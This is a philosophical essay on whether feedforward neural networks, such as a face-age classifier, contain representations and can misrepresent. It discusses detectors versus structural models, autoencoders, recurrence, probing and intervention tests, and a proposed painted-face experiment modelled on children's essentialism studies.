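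In the salt circuit, a "salt" unit switches on at the sight of white grains and produces an expectation about taste, and an error unit switches the hypothesis off if the taste does not come. The vision-language models seem to have something like the salt unit, since they recognise a dog and treat it as having the usual properties of dogs. They often lack something like the error unit, because evidence of a fifth leg is present in their internal activity and the answer stays the same. This counts against premise 4, that the network makes no assumptions that could be false, but it does not help show that these models meet premise 3.

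There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the face network. First, vision-language models produce text piece by piece, using their earlier output as input, so a long answer is not a single pass from input to output. This matters less for the main CounterCount results, where the models chose from four options without reasoning first. Second, a model trained on a large part of the internet has had far more opportunity to learn what is usual than a network trained on 2,100 faces.

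A similar test would work on a face classifier, with no language involved. An experimenter could erase the forehead lines from a photograph of an 80-year-old man and leave his white hair and lined neck alone. If a unit that normally turns on for forehead lines stayed on because the rest of the face looked old, it would be indicating lines that were not in the photograph.

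## Can a network without feedback contain a model of what it does not see?

Even if the unit for forehead lines stayed on after someone erased the lines from the photograph, it might only be a detector that other parts of the face can also activate. The philosopher Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that calling detectors representations does not help anyone understand the systems that contain them. This argument is separate from the one about wrinkles because it concerns what a state does in the system, not whether the system can find its own mistakes.

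### The job of a hidden unit

The units between a network's input and its output are its hidden units. Researchers often describe each one as detecting whatever activates it most. Salay's *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors* calls this practice ubiquitous in neuroscience and also finds it in AI. Ramsey thinks such units fail what he calls the job description challenge, which he explains in his chapter *Demands on a representational theory*. Someone who says that a state is a representation must explain how standing for something is relevant to what the state does. Similarly, if a biologist says that an organ contains a pump, we expect to hear how the part moves something from one place to another. A part that only soaks up a chemical is a sponge, even if the biologist calls it a pump.

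In a 1997 paper, Ramsey asked only whether the notion of representation helped explain anything. He later called this a mistake, because a state can explain a great deal without doing so by representing anything. A doctor could call viruses "representations" and correctly point out that they explain many illnesses, but the explanations would not depend on viruses standing for anything.

Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives a blunter example, the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger. The pin's position therefore carries information about the trigger, and guns have firing pins because of this link. Yet nobody thinks that a gun represents the pulling of its trigger. On this view, the "leg" unit in the horse-spotting network plays the same kind of role. Edges activate it, it helps to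 activate "horse", and the weights explain each step.

Morgan (2013) replies in *Representations gone mental* that this argument shows at most that being a useful detector is not enough to make something a representation. A hidden unit could be a detector and also meet whatever further condition representation requires. Fruit flies, for example, have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat, but it doesn't follow that those neurons give the fly no information about where the heat is.

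### From units to layers

Ramsey accepts that an internal model can serve as a representation. A map helps its user because its layout matches the terrain, so what it stands for is relevant to what it does. He thinks theories based on neural networks rarely include such models, but his critics think he has missed them by examining one unit at a time.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a small feedforward network that sorts surfaces into five colours by how much light they reflect at each wavelength. Its three hidden units produce three numbers for each surface, which we can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. If the points for orange surfaces lay between those for red and yellow ones, the layout would mirror how people judge colours to be related. O'Brien and Opie, in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute*, make resemblance central to their account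 of how such networks work.

Resemblance alone, however, is not enough for representation. As Morgan points out, the layout of a subway map might match the connections among some group of neurons in your brain, but the map doesn't represent your neurons. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, therefore require the resemblance to make a causal difference to success. A rat finds food in a familiar maze with the help of cells in its hippocampus, whose patterns of joint activity match the distances between places. Scrambling those patterns should make the rat do worse, and more scrambling should do more harm. Changing the maze to fit the scrambled patterns should restore the rat's performance. The rat's success thus depends on the match between the patterns and the maze, and not just on the state of its brain.

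Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use a similar test to separate models from detectors. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms. Normally its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. But an engineer could change which shape goes with which temperature, and the thermostat would work just as well, provided that each shape still set the heating correctly.

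Many hidden units differ from the strip in this respect. Suppose a unit has an activity of 0.3 for 30-year-olds, 0.4 for 40-year-olds and 0.5 for 50-year-olds, and the output layer multiplies this by 100 to give an age. If an engineer rearranges the states so that 40-year-olds produce 0.8, their output becomes 80. No single new weight would give the right age for all three groups, because multiplication depends on the order and spacing of the unit's states. A table with a separate entry for each state would work whatever the order of the states, but it would have no entry for an activity of 0.45.

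Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a second test that is harder for feedforward networks to pass. They compare a woman who walks a familiar route by turning at a church she recognises with a stranger who follows satellite navigation. The woman's surroundings control her choices, while a model largely controls the stranger's. They argue that an internal model must likewise be a source of control inside the system. It can then run when the thing it models is absent, as when a rat's place cells fire in sequence while the rat sleeps or plans a route. A network that produces a label only when given a photograph looks more like the woman who turns at the church.

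### Fuel gauges and firing pins

Morgan denies that detectors and structural representations differ in kind. The states of a fuel gauge stand in relations that mirror relations among amounts of fuel. A warning light for low oil does the same with only two states, so it also measures, but more crudely. Plants have internal clocks that match the cycle of day and night and help them time their activities. On Morgan's view, these clocks are both detectors and structural representations, but they are not mental. To learn what is special about minds, we have to look at abilities such as remembering and imagining.

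Like Morgan, Facchin thinks that some detectors meet the conditions for structural representation. But he argues, against Morgan, that meeting those conditions does not make something a representation, since detectors merely pass on causes. Both philosophers therefore reject the usual distinction between maps and detectors. Readers will probably side with Morgan if they think of detectors as being like fuel gauges, and with Facchin if they think of them as being like firing pins.

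One could say instead that the difference is a matter of degree. Morgan accepts this but thinks it doesn't affect whether something represents. It does affect whether something contains a model, because a layer with thousands of units has plenty of room for one and a warning light with two states has none. If the difference is one of degree, being made of detectors does not stop a network from containing a model.

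### Too many pictures to memorise

Poldrack argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that match the world's structure. He illustrates this with a greyscale photograph of his cat. The picture has about 1.5 million pixels, and each can take 256 shades. Two pixels allow 65,536 combinations, and there are far more possible pictures of this size than atoms in the universe, so no system could store an answer for each. Even a fruit fly, which has about 5,600 light receptors compared with our hundred million or more, could not manage by memory alone.

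A successful network must give correct answers for pictures unlike any in its training set, so it has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as a cat being three pixels lower. Many image networks apply the same small filters all over the picture, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Poldrack calls this an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of generalising over others. It helps because objects keep their identity when they move, and large things consist of smaller parts.

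Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use almost the same argument. They grant that a huge lookup table, or a feedforward network with one enormous hidden layer, could in principle replace any intelligent system. In practice, they argue, there are too many combinations of inputs, so a system has to find recurring structures, such as faces, which appear in both crowds and ballet companies. They conclude that practical systems need to infer hidden structures. But deep feedforward networks are practical systems, and they succeed with a tiny fraction of the units a table would need, so Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya have to say that these networks have found structure only in how things look.

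Poldrack's argument does not rule out the possibility that the regularities a network needs are all regularities of pictures. A filter that works equally well in every corner of a photograph reflects a fact about photographs, even if the movement of cats and cameras explains that fact. The filter's assumption is also part of the network's design and is the same for every picture, so it carries no information about the cat in a particular picture. To show that a network can have a state about something hidden in a particular case, we need an example in which the hidden thing and the visible pattern do not always occur together.

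### The machine in the box

Suppose a closed box contains a machine that is always in one of two states, A or B. Each second it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then prints a digit. In state A it prints 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. We see only the digits, and before the first one we consider A and B equally likely.

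If the first digit is 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | 1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A second passes. The machine may have switched, so before the next digit the probability of A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the second digit is 0, the probability becomes

P(A | 1, 0) = (0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) ≈ 0.42

Had the 0 been the first digit, the probability of A would have been only 0.2. The same visible digit therefore supports different conclusions about the machine, depending on what came before it. The four possible pairs give these results:

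| First digit | Second digit | Probability that the machine is now in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

A feedforward network that receives both digits together can compute the last column. In fact a single unit can do it, with a weighted sum that is accurate to within 0.001:

0.081 + 0.335 × (first digit) + 0.504 × (second digit)

This unit detects a pattern in which recent 1s count for more than earlier ones, but that description leaves out why these weights work. If the machine switched half the time, the first digit would be useless and its weight should be 0, whereas if it never switched, both digits should have the same weight. The ratio between the weights fits how long the hidden state lasts, which is a fact about the machine and not about any pair of digits.

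The example also avoids the problem with the two coloured balls, where "red ball" amounted to a tendency to produce a reading that the system already had. Here the estimate helps predict digits the machine has not yet printed. The chance that the next digit will be 1 is about 46% after 1 and 0, and about 30% after 0 and 0.

A defender of the wrinkle argument can object that none of these probabilities is a mistake. Of 1,000 cases in which the machine prints 1 and then 0, about 416 will leave it in state A. The network's 0.42 is still the best possible estimate when the machine is in A. A system that always gives the correct probability seems no more able to misrepresent than one that detects wrinkles.

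This is right about a network whose weights fit the machine perfectly, as long as its output is only a probability. But suppose someone replaces the machine with one that stays in its state with probability 0.6. After 1 and 0, the correct probability of A is now 0.24, but the network still gives 0.42. The network is wrong about how the new machine behaves, and a long run of digits would show this.

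A network may also have to give a definite verdict instead of a probability. Suppose the next layer gives the verdict "B" whenever the probability of A is below 0.5, and this verdict opens a valve that is safe to open only when the machine is in B. After the digits 1 and 0, the valve opens, but about 42% of the time the machine is in A. In those cases the verdict is false, even though it was reasonable given the two digits, just as it may have been reasonable for the walker to take a rope for a snake.

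### The face network and its decoder

The example so far depends on an outsider who knows what is in the box. The network that Higgins and colleagues trained on faces has its own standard of correctness, because it contains two networks that can be inconsistent with each other.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a photograph x into a short code z, and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the code. More exactly, the encoder gives a centre and a spread for each number in the code. These define a probability distribution, q(z|x), over the codes that might have produced the photograph. The decoder gives a distribution, p(x|z), over the photographs to expect from a code. The decoder and a starting distribution over codes, p(z), form a generative model because they specify how hidden causes produce the data.

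The decoder also implies which codes probably lie behind a given photograph. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

Calculating it exactly would mean trying every possible code. The encoder is a shortcut that estimates the answer in one pass, and the estimate can be off. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(z|x) ln [q(z|x) / p(z|x)]

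(For codes that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The gap is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose the code has just two values, "lined" and "smooth", with equal starting chances. The decoder puts dark lines on the forehead in 90% of lined faces and 10% of smooth ones. For a photograph with dark lines, it implies a probability of 0.9 for "lined". If the encoder gives 0.75, the gap is

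0.75 × ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.09

Here the encoder is wrong by the standard of a model inside the same system, so judging it wrong requires no birth date or outside observer. In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018), Kiefer and Hohwy propose this gap as a measure of misrepresentation that the system itself can access. They also define a related, objective measure, which depends on whether the system's states correspond to the facts.

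Training does not always remove the gap. When the penalty strength β is 1, the encoder's best value in this example is 0.9, the same as the decoder implies. When β is 2, the best value is 0.75, because the stronger penalty pulls it towards the starting chances. An encoder can therefore do exactly what training rewarded and still be wrong by the standard of its own decoder. A teleosemanticist and someone who judges error by the internal model would disagree about whether 0.75 is an error.

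The network makes no mistake about the painted face by the standard of either its decoder or its training. The decoder has no variable for birth dates or for whether the lines will wash off. If the encoder gives the painted woman the code for a lined face, the gap between the decoder's output and the image may be close to zero, although the woman is 25. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya are still wrong if they mean that this network can never be mistaken by its own standards.

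"Accessible to the system" is also an overstatement. The gap exists whenever the two networks disagree, but no part of the face network needs to calculate it after training. An engineer could add a check that takes less computation by running the decoder on the encoder's code and comparing the rebuilt photograph with the original. This would not require feedback, because a copy of the original could be passed forward to a final layer that subtracts one from the other. A large difference would show that the code had failed to capture the picture.

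If an engineer keeps only the encoder, it still produces the same code for every photograph, but nothing in the system specifies what a face with a given code should look like. Any mismatch between the encoder and the decoder is now in the encoder's past, and Bickhard would dismiss it for that reason. An ordinary classifier has the same limitation from the start because it never had a decoder.

The encoder's weights still fit the way faces produce photographs, much as the weights 0.335 and 0.504 fit the machine in the box. Whether this counts as containing a model depends on what we want a model to do. The encoder can match a photograph to its code, as the model would, but it cannot use the model to produce a face or to work out what the same face would look like with another hairstyle.

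### An error signal without a loop

The salt circuit relies on feedback. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya give the "salt" unit a connection back to itself, which keeps it on until the tasting. The "salt" and "sugar" units also suppress each other as competing explanations of the input.

A feedforward network can also detect that white grains are not salt, if it receives the look and the taste together. Let each input be 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent. Three units in successive layers are enough:

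salt = max(0, looking + white − 1)

error = max(0, salt + tasting − salty − 1)

still salt = max(0, salt − error)

The first unit switches on at the sight of white grains. The second switches on only if there was reason to expect salt, someone tasted the grains, and they did not taste salty. The third cancels the hypothesis that the grains are salt if there was an error.

| After seeing white grains | tasting | salty | error | still salt |
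|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tastes them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| They taste salty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| They do not taste salty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This answers the wrinkle argument's claim that networks without feedback cannot detect their own errors. In a single pass, the error unit compares an expectation based on the first observation with what happened in the second. The unit is a pattern detector, but the error units in the original circuit are too.

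A defender can reply that the hard part is remembering the first observation until the second arrives, and that whoever delivers the two together has already done it. That is a fair reply, since the network for faces gets one photograph at a time and adding such a unit to it would achieve nothing. But the objection is now about memory and what the network receives, rather than the direction in which signals flow.

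### Unrolling the loop

The same trick works for any network with feedback, provided that it runs for a fixed number of steps. A network of this kind, called a recurrent network, combines its previous state h with each new input x by the same rule g:

h₁ = g(h₀, x₁), h₂ = g(h₁, x₂), h₃ = g(h₂, x₃)

To unroll the recurrent network over three steps, an engineer makes three copies of it and stacks them. The first copy computes h₁ and passes it to the second, which computes h₂ and passes it to the third. Signals now travel only forwards, and the stack gives the same outputs as the loop.

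So if the recurrent network represents salt because of how its successive states affect one another and the output, the unrolled network should too. Anyone who denies this has to explain why it matters whether a network uses one set of units three times or three sets once each. There may be a reason, but it can't be that the unrolled network makes fewer mistakes or detects fewer of them.

Unrolling makes a network much larger, though. A recurrent network with 1,000 units needs 100,000 when unrolled over 100 steps. A robot that updated its state ten times a second would need 864,000 copies of its network to run for a day, as well as a store of everything it had sensed, and it could not take another step without another copy. For the machine in the box, a recurrent network only has to carry forward one number, the current probability of A, however many digits arrive. A lookup table for 20 digits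 would need 1,048,576 entries. Feedback is thus another way to avoid the problem of size that Poldrack describes.

Unrolling also shows how a feedforward network could partly meet Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second test. Suppose a network receives two frames of a video in which a ball rolls from the 1-metre mark to the 3-metre mark and is about to go behind a screen. One layer calculates that the ball moves 2 metres per frame. Each later layer adds another 2 metres, so successive layers hold the positions 5, 7 and 9 metres. The input starts this process, but the network computes the steps itself. The sequence matches the ball's path, including the part behind the screen. If someone behind the screen catches the ball at 5 metres, the 7 stands for a position that the ball never reaches.

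Many language models have no loops inside a single pass, but they read their own earlier output, so the text forms a loop outside the network and serves as a memory. A model could write that a substance is salt, read a report that it does not taste salty, and then write that the first answer was wrong. An argument about networks that keep no trace of their earlier outputs may apply to a single pass, but it doesn't apply to a model used this way.

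### What feedback may still add

Recurrence can sustain a state indefinitely after its cause has gone. This matters for decoupling, in which a state does its job while the thing it stands for is absent. Poldrack counts it as decoupling when experimenters use light to activate cells in a mouse's visual cortex and the mouse behaves as if it had seen something. Feedforward networks easily meet that standard, because an engineer can switch on any unit by hand and the later layers will respond as usual. But a row of dominoes also meets it, since we can push over the second one and the third will fall. A system that starts or sustains the activity itself offers better evidence of decoupling. A recurrent network can do this with no input, whereas a feedforward network without input can only give the same fixed output each time.

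Feedback also reduces the number of connections needed to use one piece of knowledge to retrieve another. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya point out that if a system knows N facts about something, connecting every fact to every other takes about N² connections, while connecting each fact to a central unit and back takes 2N. For 100 facts about salt, that is 200 connections instead of 10,000. This reduction depends on signals being able to travel both to and from the central unit, so that the taste of salt can bring to mind its colour and vice versa.

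A recurrent network also revises differently. In the three-unit example, "salt" and "still salt" are separate units, and the first stays on even after the error. In the salt circuit, the error switches off the state that was wrong, and everything the system does next starts from the corrected state. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think a practical system would combine a model with detectors in this way. The model predicts what the detectors will register, and any mismatch corrects the model before it drifts too far from the world.

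The correction may require the system to act. A network that receives the look and taste of the grains together does not determine whether anyone tastes them. If the network controls a robot's arm, its output affects its next input, so there is a feedback loop through the world even though there is none inside the network. The robot could reach for the grains and taste them. But if the robot has no memory anywhere, the network would receive the taste with no record of having classified the grains as salt.

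## What would count as evidence that a network represents something?

Someone who designs a three-unit network for salt by hand knows what each unit is for. A trained network may have billions of weights, none of them chosen by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its internal states stand for. They first need to decide which results would count as evidence that a state represents something.

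### A model that takes "waltzes" for a verb

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into tests that researchers can run. In one of its invented examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That would explain the error only if some state inside the model represents parts of speech and has misrepresented this noun as a verb.

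To test such claims, Harding divides the system S at one of its layers. The encoder is everything up to that layer, and it turns an input s into a list of numbers, h(s). The decoder is everything after it, and it turns those numbers into the output:

h(s) = S_Enc(s)

S(s) = S_Dec(h(s))

(This decoder need not rebuild the input, as the one in the face network does.) The system performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Z is the property in question, here the part of speech. Harding writes h(D) for the layer's activity across all the inputs in the task, and she proposes three criteria for saying that this activity represents Z:

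- Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

She doesn't claim that these are necessary and sufficient conditions, since different theories of representation would fill them in differently.

### Reading the activity and changing it

To test whether a layer's activity carries information about part of speech, a researcher trains a probe on the activity for words whose part of speech is known, then tests it on new words. Suppose half the words are nouns and half are verbs. Without the activity, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new words is 0.2 bits, the uncertainty that remains given the activity can't be more than 0.2 bits, because no probe can have an average loss lower than that uncertainty. The activity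 therefore carries at least 0.8 bits of information about part of speech.

To test whether the model uses information about a property, the researcher changes the model's activity and watches the output. Harding calls the change an ablate intervention if it makes the property harder to read from the activity. Suppose the model correctly classifies "John danced a waltz" as grammatical, and the probe gives "waltz" a 95% chance of being a noun. The researcher alters the activity, h(s), until the probe gives 50%. If the model was using this information, it should now give a lower probability that the sentence is grammatical.

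The result could be misleading unless the intervention meets two requirements. It has to work on every probe that could plausibly stand in for the decoder, because the decoder might not read the activity the way a particular probe does. It also has to leave other properties, such as whether John is singular, almost unchanged. Harding calls this second requirement the control condition.

The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, each should get about 50%. If the model switches to "was", its answer may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural.

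A "modify" intervention pushes the probes towards an answer the researcher has chosen, and a "correct" intervention pushes them towards the true answer. Suppose the probe assigns 90% to "verb" and 10% to "noun" for the word "waltzes". The researcher alters h(s) until the probe assigns 95% to "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If the model now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, h(s) had misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If that probability stays the same, the researcher's explanation is wrong, at least for that layer.

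Harding points out that the shortcut of copying in the activity from a similar sentence, such as "John danced tangos across the room", assumes the model represents "tangos" correctly, which nobody has shown. This substitution shows what would have happened if the layer had been in the state it enters for another sentence, and that state may be wrong too.

What counts as true in these tests depends on the task the researcher chooses. Harding defines truth this way on purpose, to set aside whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Her test can therefore show that a state is wrong relative to the task and that the error affects the output. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya could accept such a result and still say that the system has made no mistake from its own perspective.

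### What a successful probe leaves open

Without an intervention, a successful probe is weak evidence that a network represents something, because the later layers may not use the information the probe decodes.

A probe may also succeed by computing the property itself. A layer's activity often preserves nearly everything in the input, so a large enough probe can calculate almost anything from it. Someone could train a deep network to estimate age from the raw pixels of a photograph, but its success wouldn't show that the pixels represent age. Researchers therefore often restrict probes to weighted sums of the layer's activity. Harding also describes a check in which researchers shuffle the labels, so that each word gets an arbitrary one. If a probe learns the shuffled labels, it has enough capacity to memorise, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the layer represents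 the property.

Failing to find a representation is also weak evidence that the network lacks it. *Representation biases* discusses a small feedforward network trained to output two features of its input. The easy feature could be computed with a weighted sum, while the hard one needed a much more complicated function. The network output both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%. A researcher who looked for the main sources of variation would have found the easy feature and could have missed the hard one.

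Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. When researchers compared networks by which inputs produced similar activity, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked much like one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first and can compute hard features in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity.

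The paper's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state looks meaningless to someone without the key, although the calculation depends on the content of the data. This shows that a system can use information that no simple probe could find, though homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical purposes and trained networks probably don't work this way.

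Interventions help only with features that researchers have already thought to look for. If a researcher changes one feature strongly enough, its effect may mask those of others that normally contribute. In a face network, a layer's activity might vary mostly with facial lines and only slightly with a better clue to age. Someone who tested only the strongest signal would conclude that the network was a wrinkle detector.

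### A map of Toronto

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, and leaves open whether they are also necessary. A map of Toronto illustrates them:

- Information: the map carries information about the streets.
- Exploitability: someone can use that information to get around. If the map were only good for soaking up spilled milk, it would fail.
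- Behaviour: using the information makes it possible to behave in a street-related way that holds up when circumstances change a little.
- Role: the map is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. It also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but this has no role in anything the user does, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his criteria for representation. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes, but Yetman thinks accuracy alone explains neither. Someone who reads an accurate map with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, even though nobody can know something false.

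Harding could reply that what a map represents depends on the task. For someone who drives only on highways, the map's mistakes about side streets are irrelevant. Yetman anticipates this reply and thinks it concedes too much, because a person's map of Toronto should help explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and how they make any other trip in the city.

She has a better reply that doesn't depend on the task. She requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and says only that it typically makes performance worse. Both of Yetman's examples are consistent with this. In fact, the highway map misrepresents the side streets whether or not anyone drives on them. His examples show that error and failure don't always occur together, but not that something can represent without being able to misrepresent.

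However, they expose a weakness in the correct intervention. If a later layer has adapted to a bias in an earlier one, correcting the earlier layer may make the output worse, and a researcher who judged only by the output would wrongly conclude that the earlier layer had been right.

### Departing from an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* looks for misrepresentation in the difference between what a network does and the algorithm it approximately follows. Its example is a task with two pairs of items, say two shapes and two faces. The network has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

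B₁ = whether the two shapes are the same

B₂ = whether the two faces have the same expression

C = whether B₁ and B₂ agree

Suppose x₃ and x₄ stand for the expressions on the two faces. In a small feedforward network built by hand, two hidden units compare them:

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the expressions are the same, both units are 0. If they differ, one of the units is positive. Whether the units are equal therefore corresponds to B₂. To check this, a researcher can run the network on two smiling faces but replace the values of H₃ and H₄ with those for a smile and a frown. The output should be the one the algorithm gives when B₂ is "different" and B₁ is left alone. If the network and the algorithm agree under all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that it leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects of interventions.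 (In a trained network, the researcher may have to look for B₂ in a combination of many units.)

The disjunction problem also arises when we use algorithms instead of causes to decide what a state means. Suppose a different network follows the algorithm except that a smile and a smirk put it into the state for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to have misrepresented the faces as having the same expression. But another algorithm, in which B₂ means "the same expression, or a smile and a smirk", fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm it has made no mistake.

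The paper suggests two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. First, a larger system may treat the response to the smirk as an error and tend to correct it. Second, the simpler algorithm may be more useful for predicting what the network will do. Only the second reason can apply to a network with fixed weights that is not part of a larger system.

Simplicity is a reason to prefer "the same expression" to the strange alternative, but it gives the opposite result for the wrinkle detector. The rule "add up the lines" fits that unit exactly, for painted faces as well as real ones, while "work out how old the person is" is more complicated and fits less well. By this standard, the unit has followed its algorithm correctly. A network that combined lines with hair, neck, posture and lighting would be different, because "estimate the person's age" might be the simplest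 description that predicted its answers well. Its response to the painted woman would then depart from that description.

### What a plain detector passes

Suppose the wrinkle detector is part of a network trained on birth dates. Its activity carries information about age, and the network uses that information. If a researcher changes its output for the painted woman from 1.1 to 0, the network answers "young", which is correct. The unit therefore seems to meet all three of Harding's criteria for representing age.

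The control condition complicates this result. The unit produces a single number that carries information about both age and lines, so any intervention that changes one also changes the other. Harding allows that in some such cases there may be no fact about which property the activity represents. In a network with separate states for lines and age, a researcher could lower the age estimate without changing the reading of the lines.

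The two tests that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya call for, decoupling and an error signal, are stricter.

An intervention partly tests for decoupling, because it changes the state while the input stays the same. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, use interventions this way on image networks. They note that someone who thinks "if it were raining" is thinking about rain when there isn't any, and they describe their method as only a first step towards testing for that ability. Intervention isn't enough because an experimenter can also push over the second domino in a row, and that doesn't show that the domino represents anything. A better test would be to give the system a task that requires the state when the thing it supposedly represents is absent, such as predicting what is behind a screen, and then check that the state does the same job as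 when the thing is visible.

The test for an error signal has to separate a mismatch from an unusual input. If a unit switches on when grains turn out not to be salty, it may only be detecting the lack of salt. The researcher should therefore keep the taste the same and vary what the system expects:

| Expected substance | Taste | Error signal | Detector for "not salty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Salty | Off | Off |
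| Salt | Not salty | On | On |
| Sugar | Salty | On | Off |
| Sugar | Not salty | Off | On |

The researcher should also activate the unit directly. If the system uses the unit as an error signal, it should then drop its current hypothesis.

The wrinkle detector does well on the looser tests and badly on the stricter ones:

| Test | Result for the wrinkle detector |
|---|---|
| Information about age | Passes |
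| Use of that information | Passes, but the test cannot separate age from lines |
| Misrepresentation relative to the task | Passes if the task is to report age, with the same reservation |
| Yetman's four conditions | Passes |
| Departure from the simplest algorithm that fits | Fails, because "add up the lines" fits exactly |
| Decoupling | Passes only when an experimenter switches the unit on |
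| Error signal | Fails |

A network that passes the looser tests may therefore be no more than a detector. This isn't a problem for someone like Artiga, who counts many detectors as representations. But to settle the dispute about the painted face, we need a test that gives different results for a wrinkle detector and a network that estimates age.

### A raccoon painted as a skunk

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with children, who might sort animals only by how they look. In work published in 1989, Frank Keil told children stories in which doctors changed one thing to look like another. JoVE, which publishes videos of experiments, describes how to run the study with children aged 5, 7 and 9. In one story, the doctors shave and dye a raccoon until it is black and white, and attach containers of foul-smelling liquid. The child sees pictures from before and after, and decides whether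 the animal is now a raccoon or a skunk.

The child hears 16 stories, half about natural things and half about man-made ones. An answer scores 1 if the child says the thing has become something else, 2 if the child is unsure and 3 if the child says it is still what it was. Average scores rise with age for animals but stay at about 1.25 for man-made things, because children of all these ages accept that a coffeepot can become a bird feeder. The man-made things are an important control, since a child who simply repeated the original name would score 3 every time.

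*Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews four decades of related research. By the age of 7 or 8, children generally judge that a raccoon cannot turn into a skunk. In other tasks, children predict traits they haven't been shown. For example, they hear about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, and then say whether it will prefer carrots or a banana. By 4 or 5, they tend to choose carrots. In *Insides and essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) asked children aged 3 to 5 about such inborn traits and about the insides of things.

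Children who answer this way usually don't know what makes a rabbit a rabbit, but they assume that something does, and this assumption affects their answers. Gelman compares this to a planet around another star, which astronomers can detect by its pull on the star without seeing it. According to the wrinkle argument, feedforward networks have no such assumptions, so the same indirect method should be useful for testing them.

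In *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, Asplin (1998) repeated Keil's study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and also asked what the animal's babies would look like. The seven-year-olds usually said the animal had changed and its babies would look like its new form. The ten-year-olds and adults often said it hadn't changed and its babies would look like the original. But some participants thought the animal had become something else but would still have babies like the original. Asplin would have missed this assumption about the babies if she had asked only for the animal's name.

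She also used animals that the participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. The participants gave the same kinds of answers about these as about familiar animals, which suggests that they were applying a general rule about animals rather than recalling facts about raccoons.

### Washing the face

A test for the painted face can use the same method. It needs a network that accepts two pictures and a question. A classifier that takes one photograph and returns one number can't take the test, which is different from failing it. But the network doesn't need feedback, because it can receive both pictures at once. The test would go as follows:

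1. Train a probe to read age from one of the network's internal layers, using ordinary faces.
2. Show the network a 25-year-old woman with painted wrinkles, and leave the second picture blank. Suppose the probe reads 70.
3. Ask about traits that the photograph doesn't show. Does she remember the moon landing of 1969? Can she hear very high-pitched sounds? Also ask about something unrelated to age, such as her blood group.
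4. Run the network again with a second picture that reveals the paint. In this picture someone has wiped her cheek with a towel, and there are brown smears on the towel. The painted lines on her forehead are still there.
5. Read the age estimate and ask the questions again.

It is important that the forehead lines stay. If the second picture showed a clean, smooth face, a network that only added up lines would also lower its estimate. Other pairs of pictures provide further controls. The estimates here are invented to show the pattern:

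| First picture | Second picture | Network that adds up lines | Network that estimates age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted woman | Blank | 70 | 70 |
| Painted woman | Brown smears on the towel, forehead lines still there | 70 | 25 |
| Old man, lamp to one side | Clean towel, lines still there | 70 | 70 |
| Old man, lamp to one side | Lamp in front, lines faded | 45 | 70 |

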